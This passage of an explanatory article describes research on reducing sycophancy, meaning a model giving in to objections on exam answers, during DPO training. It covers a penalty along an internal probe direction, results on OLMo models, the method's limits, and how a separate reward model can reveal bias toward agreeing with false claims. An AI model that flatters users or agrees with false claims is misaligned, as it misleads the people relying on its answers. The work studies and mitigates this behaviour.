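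The model can still learn to prefer the chosen response for being clearer or more accurate, but relying on v raises the loss. Because v can shift as the model changes, the researchers re-estimated it every 10 steps in the run they analysed most closely.

With this penalty, OLMo-3-7B kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks, while its rate of giving in stayed close to the SFT model's. Results were similar with OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, and suitable values of λ lay between 0.1 and 1 at every size. The AUROC of the original probe for giving in fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a refitted probe still separated the two kinds of answer perfectly.

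The exact form of the penalty matters, since versions that estimated the contribution by adding noise along v, or by swapping in another example's activity, did not work. Fel and colleagues suspect that the successful version works because it changes the direction of each update, whereas the methods that failed work only if the data contains some sycophancy.

The evidence covers only one form of sycophancy, since the conversations used to find v and the tests of the trained model both involved objections to answers on multiple-choice exam questions. The same penalty may not reduce unwarranted praise or bad personal advice. The method also needs examples of the unwanted behaviour and access to the model's internal activity, and calculating the penalty adds computation to each training step.

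Reliance shaping needs no reward model, and its success shows that DPO on OLMo 3's pairs does not have to increase sycophancy. The method may be just as useful for RLHF, because its formula works for any single number a network produces, including a reward model's score. Developers could therefore try to train a reward model that recognizes agreement without rewarding it. Fel and colleagues mention this as a goal, but their sycophancy experiments used only DPO.

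### What a separate reward model makes easier

A separate reward model lets developers look for a bias before they train the policy. They can write agreeing and correcting answers to the same false claims, then compare the scores to estimate the penalty for correcting. DPO's implicit reward does not exist until the policy has been trained, and in the experiments described earlier it judged unfamiliar wording less reliably than a separate reward model did.

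Corrections also take less compute to test with a reward model. With best-of-N sampling, a developer can score one set of responses and see which are selected under several values of the penalty weight λ, without training anything. Each new margin in DPO requires another training run. The advantage is smaller once the developer moves to PPO, which also needs a new run for each penalty.

During PPO, a sound reward model can also penalize new kinds of flattery as they appear, which basic DPO cannot do.

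DPO doesn't require training a reward model, keeping it in memory, or generating and scoring new responses throughout training. Some methods for reducing sycophancy bring back part of this work. PlurPO, for example, has no reward model, but it repeatedly generates responses and asks a judge about them, much as online DPO does.

Developers who prefer DPO could still train a small reward model on the same preference pairs and use it only for inspection. If it scored answers that agree with false claims above answers that correct them, the developers would have a reason to examine the labels before training the chatbot. The opposite result would be less informative because DPO can generalize differently from the same pairs, so they would still need to test the finished chatbot.
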